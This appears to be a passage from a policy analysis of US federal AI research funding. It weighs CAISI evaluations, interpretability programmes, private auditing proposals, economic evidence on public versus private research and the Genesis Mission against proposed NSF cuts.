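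CAISI is also supposed to convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share lessons about evaluations. These meetings cost little, so a lack of money would be a poor reason to skip them, but they do require CAISI to have stable leadership and results it is willing to discuss.

Testbeds, which the plan calls for in fields such as agriculture, transport and healthcare, cost much more because they need equipment, staff and secure facilities. The testbeds NSF has promised compete with the agency's other research for money. A cut to NSF on the scale of the request would probably hurt testbeds more than any other evaluation task.

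### Interpretability, control and robustness

The plan treats the poor understanding of AI models as a security problem, because the armed forces can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. Besides the programme DARPA is to lead with CAISI and NSF, it includes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

Early readers disagreed about how significant this was. ARI's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* described it as a call for "major investment". AEI called it a "nod" to a partnership that "lacks the urgency and scale this issue demands", and wanted a dedicated national effort. AEI's reading fits the text better, because the plan commits no money to the programme and sets no deadline for it.

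DARPA, the programme's lead agency, gets its money through the defence budget, so cuts to NSF and NIST would weaken only its partners. For the same reason, the NSF and NIST budgets can't show whether DARPA has started the programme or how much it is spending on it.

CAISI seems to have a small role in interpretability. None of the five focus areas NIST listed for it in March 2026 mentions the subject. They cover domestic AI adoption, the international environment for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The FY2027 increase is for testing models, which can show that a model behaves dangerously without showing why.

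The plan also calls for interpretability to be a priority in the new national strategy for AI research, which the White House science office leads. That office's budget would stay at about $8 million in FY2027, and its authorised staff has grown from 24 in FY2025 to 33, according to the House Science Committee. The science cuts therefore would not explain a late or weak strategy. But the strategy only guides spending, and the agencies still need money to carry it out.

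NSF matters most for university research because it was the largest federal funder of computer science at universities in FY2024, according to the committee. NSF divides its AI budget table by directorate, so the table doesn't show how much goes to interpretability or safety. If funding for that work fell in proportion to the rest of NSF's AI funding, the FY2027 request would cut it by about a third from the FY2025 plan. The loss could be larger, because some of the mathematics and computer science that the work relies on does not count as AI and would have less protection.

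The number of research groups might fall further, since NSF expected to make fewer than half as many research grants as under its FY2025 plan. Established laboratories might keep their funding while new ones fail to get started. This is a particular risk in a young field where researchers disagree about which methods work.

The House's smaller cut to NSF would probably do less damage, though NSF would largely decide how much of the cut fell on interpretability. Congress has also provided some help outside ordinary grants. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* reports that the FY2026 law included $30 million in new money for NAIRR. Academics can use NAIRR's computing power to study how models work.

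### Whether private auditors could do the work

A small CAISI might be enough if private auditors can test AI systems, and the administration has leaned toward this approach. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

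Companies pay for private audits, so the work doesn't depend on Congress, and audit firms can offer higher salaries than NIST. But a company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms and assign them to companies. Fees that companies opt to pay would fund the system. They compare it to financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' books. They favour private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts. Their plan would not need a large federal testing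 staff, but it would need officials who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

Even well-run private audits would cover only part of CAISI's work. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hire an American auditor to look for backdoors or censorship in its models. Private firms would also struggle to test for some weapons risks, because the relevant knowledge is often classified. And audit results mean little without agreed methods. ARI's letter describes standards, test methods and objective evaluation techniques as "prerequisites" for effective federal oversight of AI, and NIST is the agency that develops them. Relying more on private auditors would therefore increase the government's need for the NIST measurement research whose funding the FY2027 request would hold flat.

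## Whether private investment and the Genesis Mission fill the gap

Companies spend far more on AI than NSF and NIST do, and they could replace some of the research the cuts threaten, especially work that improves their own products. Studies of other fields suggest that companies would replace less of the open basic research and would not train enough new researchers. The Genesis Mission brings some new money, but most of its announced funding comes from existing budgets, and the mission mainly pays for using AI in other sciences.

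### The case for relying on private money

Investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. That is over 100 times the $965 million NSF planned to spend on AI in FY2025. The largest technology companies spend even more from their own revenue. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $650 billion in capital spending for the year.

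Most of the $650 billion buys data centres and their chips. Some of that equipment runs experiments, but much of it serves customers, so the total is a poor measure of research spending. Still, 0.15% of it would match everything NSF planned to spend on AI.

The British biochemist Terence Kealey made a more general case in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), arguing that government funding displaces private funding and that Britain industrialised with very little state support for science. Kealey also argued that companies have good reasons to do basic research, because they need their own scientists to understand and copy rivals' discoveries. If Kealey is right, companies and donors would step in after a cut to NSF.

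The economist Austan Goolsbee gave a narrower reason for doubt in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). The supply of scientists grows slowly, so much of any increase in federal research money goes into higher pay for the same people. Companies then have to pay them more too. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve could be 30% to 50% too high. Public research would then return less per dollar than those estimates suggest, but it could still be worthwhile. The effect is probably small in AI today, where companies rather than universities set the highest salaries.

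### Why companies might still spend too little

Richard Nelson gave the standard economic reason to doubt that private investment will fill the gap in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A company that discovers a general principle usually can't stop others from using it. It therefore ignores the benefits to others when deciding how much research to fund, and spends less than would be best for society.

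The history of the transformer supports both sides. Google researchers published this design, which underlies most of today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, one of Google's most serious competitors. So companies do pay for basic AI research and sometimes give it away, as Kealey would expect. But Google could not keep most of the benefits, and companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, citing competition as one reason.

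### What happened when public funding changed

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), by Babina, He, Howell and colleagues, is the closest study to the present case. It linked grant records from 22 universities to patents, publications and census data on careers, and looked at researchers whose narrow field had suddenly lost a large part of its federal funding. Private funders made up some of the loss, but they paid for different work and kept more of it to themselves. The researchers published less and started fewer high-tech companies, but they patented more. The lost papers tended to be better and more focused on basic research than average, while the extra patents were of lower quality.

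Those cuts were temporary and hit one field at a time. A long cut across most of NSF could do more damage, because researchers would have fewer other federal programmes to turn to. But it could also prompt more private funding, since companies and donors have little reason to replace federal money they expect to return.

Kealey's theory predicts that private research spending falls when public spending rises. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found the opposite in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), which used data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. To isolate the effect of public funding, they used changes in defence research budgets, which governments make largely for military reasons. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending there rose by about 5%. This is good evidence against Kealey's prediction, but it concerns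 public money paid to companies, and NSF mostly funds universities.

University research has a more mixed effect on companies. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon, Cioaca and colleagues, 2023) separates this research into published knowledge, inventions and trained people. Established companies hardly changed their research in response to published knowledge alone. They did less research in response to university inventions, perhaps because start-ups used those inventions to compete with them. But they innovated more when universities trained more PhD scientists. The NSF cuts may therefore hurt AI companies most by reducing the number of trainees, since the FY2027 request would cut the number of graduate students NSF supports by about two-thirds.

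*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates that the return on non-defence public research is well over 100%, and that government research accounts for a fifth or more of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War. The study examines what followed major changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including NSF. The gains took many years to appear, so healthy productivity figures in 2027 would not show that the cuts were harmless. Estimates over such long periods are uncertain because much else changes.

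Two newer studies estimated the effects of large cuts. González, Montecino and Ramaswamy, economists at American University, estimated in 2025 that a 25% cut to public research spending would eventually make the US economy 3.8% smaller. Their model relies on earlier estimates of the returns to research, so the result is not independent evidence that those returns are high. *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat, 2025) found that more than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had some link to NIH-funded research that probably would not have been funded if the agency's budget had been 40% smaller. These links don't prove that the drugs would never have existed without that research, but they show that companies draw widely on grants that look marginal when the government awards them.

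### How far these results carry over to AI

Private money probably covers more basic research in AI than in most sciences. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to the Stanford report, and companies such as Google and Anthropic publish interpretability research. They can also study the internals of their most capable models, which university researchers usually can't. A company gains directly from knowing why its model fails, so it has a reason to pay for some of this work even if rivals learn from it.

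Universities still produced more of the most highly cited AI research than companies did. They also train most of the people companies hire, and they can study questions about a company's products that the company doesn't want answered. Companies are least likely to replace NSF money for research with no obvious product, for independent checks on AI systems, and for the mathematics and other sciences that AI draws on. The first two are among the plan's goals.

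### What the Genesis Mission is

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order required the Department of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, a system linking federal supercomputers, laboratories, scientific data and AI models. The goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission, and Kratsios's office coordinates the other agencies, according to the House Science Committee.

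Gil told Congress that the mission would "multiply the return on taxpayer investment", according to Nextgov's *AI, quantum computing, fusion energy remain Energy’s top research priorities* (2025). This is the best argument that Genesis could make up for the cuts. The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories have computers and instruments that no university could afford, and if AI makes each scientist much more productive, the country could get as much science from fewer grants.

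The Genesis Mission aims to double research productivity by about 2035, but NSF's grants would need such a gain almost immediately to make up for the cut in the FY2027 request. Nobody yet knows whether Genesis will meet its goal.

### How much of the money is new

The Genesis Mission order had no defined budget. The first money came from the tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI and its nuclear weapons agency another $115 million for AI. In December 2025 the department announced $320 million in awards, funded by that law and its other appropriations, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). Most of the award money went to national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025).

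In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited teams from universities, laboratories and companies to compete for $293 million in Genesis Mission awards. Phase I awards run from $500,000 to $750,000, and Phase II awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, traced most of the mission's funding to the department's regular appropriations or the laboratories' discretionary research funds.

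The largest direct request is $1.2 billion in FY2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. Congress gave the office nothing for FY2026. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the administration would take the money from funds Congress appropriated for hydrogen projects under the Biden-era infrastructure law. The request would therefore increase AI funding without adding new federal money.

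In July 2026, Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion" for the mission from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not break down the total by agency or year, and the contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as grants. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told Congress the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. NSF's share cannot offset a cut to NSF, because it is already part of NSF's budget.

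| Genesis funding | $ millions | Source | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 law | 265 | One-time funds from Congress | Yes |
| December 2025 awards | 320 | The 2025 law and existing appropriations | Partly |
| March 2026 call | 293 | Mostly existing appropriations | Mostly not |
| FY2027 request | 1,200 | Unspent hydrogen funds | New to AI, if Congress agrees |
| July 2026 pledge | over 5,000 | Budgets of more than 15 agencies | No sign that it is |

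These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some dollars twice. The only clearly new money is the $265 million from the 2025 law, which Congress passed months before Genesis existed.

The FY2027 request would also cut the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds physics, computing and other basic research, by $1.1 billion, to $7.14 billion (Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). All the offices under Gil, including the new one, would together gain $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. That is about 2% of the $4.8 billion the administration wants to cut from NSF.

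*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil has disputed reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis. The budget request shows that for 2027 the administration wanted to expand AI computing and shrink most of the department's other science, including research in mathematics and computing. It doesn't establish what happened to individual research programmes in 2026.

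House appropriators prefer to fund both. Their bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, with more for AI and Genesis (House Appropriations Committee, *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary*). But they asked for more detail on Genesis's cost and infrastructure needs (AGU, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its energy bill on 12 November, and neither bill is law.

### Comparing Genesis with the fall in NSF funding

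NSF's research obligations fell by $1.9 billion in FY2026. The Energy Department's $293 million Genesis Mission funding call equals about 15% of that drop. Even if the department awarded twice as much, the money would cover less than a third of the drop.

The comparison also overstates Genesis's contribution, because the call happened once and some of its awards last three years. In October 2026 the department announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million. Spread evenly over three years, they come to $53 million a year, or about 3% of NSF's one-year fall. That fall may shrink, since the agency can still spend its carryover. But if Congress ever agrees to cut NSF's budget by half, a one-time call cannot replace the lost annual funding.

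Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected, and national laboratories lead 87, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Critics who describe Genesis as a programme only for the national laboratories are therefore wrong about this part of it. But NSF made about 2,400 fewer awards in FY2026 than the year before, and the 168 university-led projects equal 7% of that drop. The $1.2 billion request would do less for universities directly, since it would mostly pay for supercomputers and infrastructure at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. University researchers might get time on the machines, but they would still need grants to pay students and staff.

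The department has started to support people as well as projects. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October it announced $96 million for early-career researchers, along with a new graduate fellowship programme. This is the part of Genesis closest to what NSF does.

### Using AI for science and doing research on AI

Even a much larger Genesis Mission would be an imperfect substitute, because it mostly uses AI as a tool. The October awards include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures for training biology models, and faster calculations in particle physics (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). A team could succeed at any of these without learning anything about why AI models behave as they do.

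The White House's July announcement lists 18 challenges for the Genesis Mission, from childhood cancer to nuclear forensics. One of them, autonomous laboratories, is almost the same as a task in the AI Action Plan and involves the same three agencies, so Genesis helps the plan there. None of the 18 is about evaluating AI models, explaining their outputs or keeping them under control.

Some Genesis money will probably improve AI itself, because researchers sometimes invent general methods while working on specific scientific problems, and the department is also building its own AI models. But this would be a by-product, whereas the plan includes basic AI research and interpretability as goals in their own right.

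### Ramzanali's objection and the replies

Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but objected to pairing it with a cut of about 55% to NSF. He told Liu that Genesis should be one part of a larger federal research effort. Like Duffy and Elbaum, he said that progress in AI also depends on other sciences.

NSF replied that its work complements the Department of Energy's, that Genesis and NAIRR are both essential, and that the agencies coordinate in areas such as education. Gil said at a think tank in April 2026 that Genesis is more than a grant programme and aims to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. He also argued that the US has no time to lose against China and that the government has too few AI supercomputers.

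Gil's points are good reasons to fund Genesis. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives another. He argues that the advantage in AI will go to the country that spreads it most effectively through research and industry, even if another country builds the best systems. But spreading AI also takes skilled people and strong links between universities and industry, and NSF helps provide both. In its reply, NSF largely concedes Ramzanali's point, because if the two programmes complement each other, each needs the other's work to continue, and an increase for one is a poor reason to cut the other by more than half.
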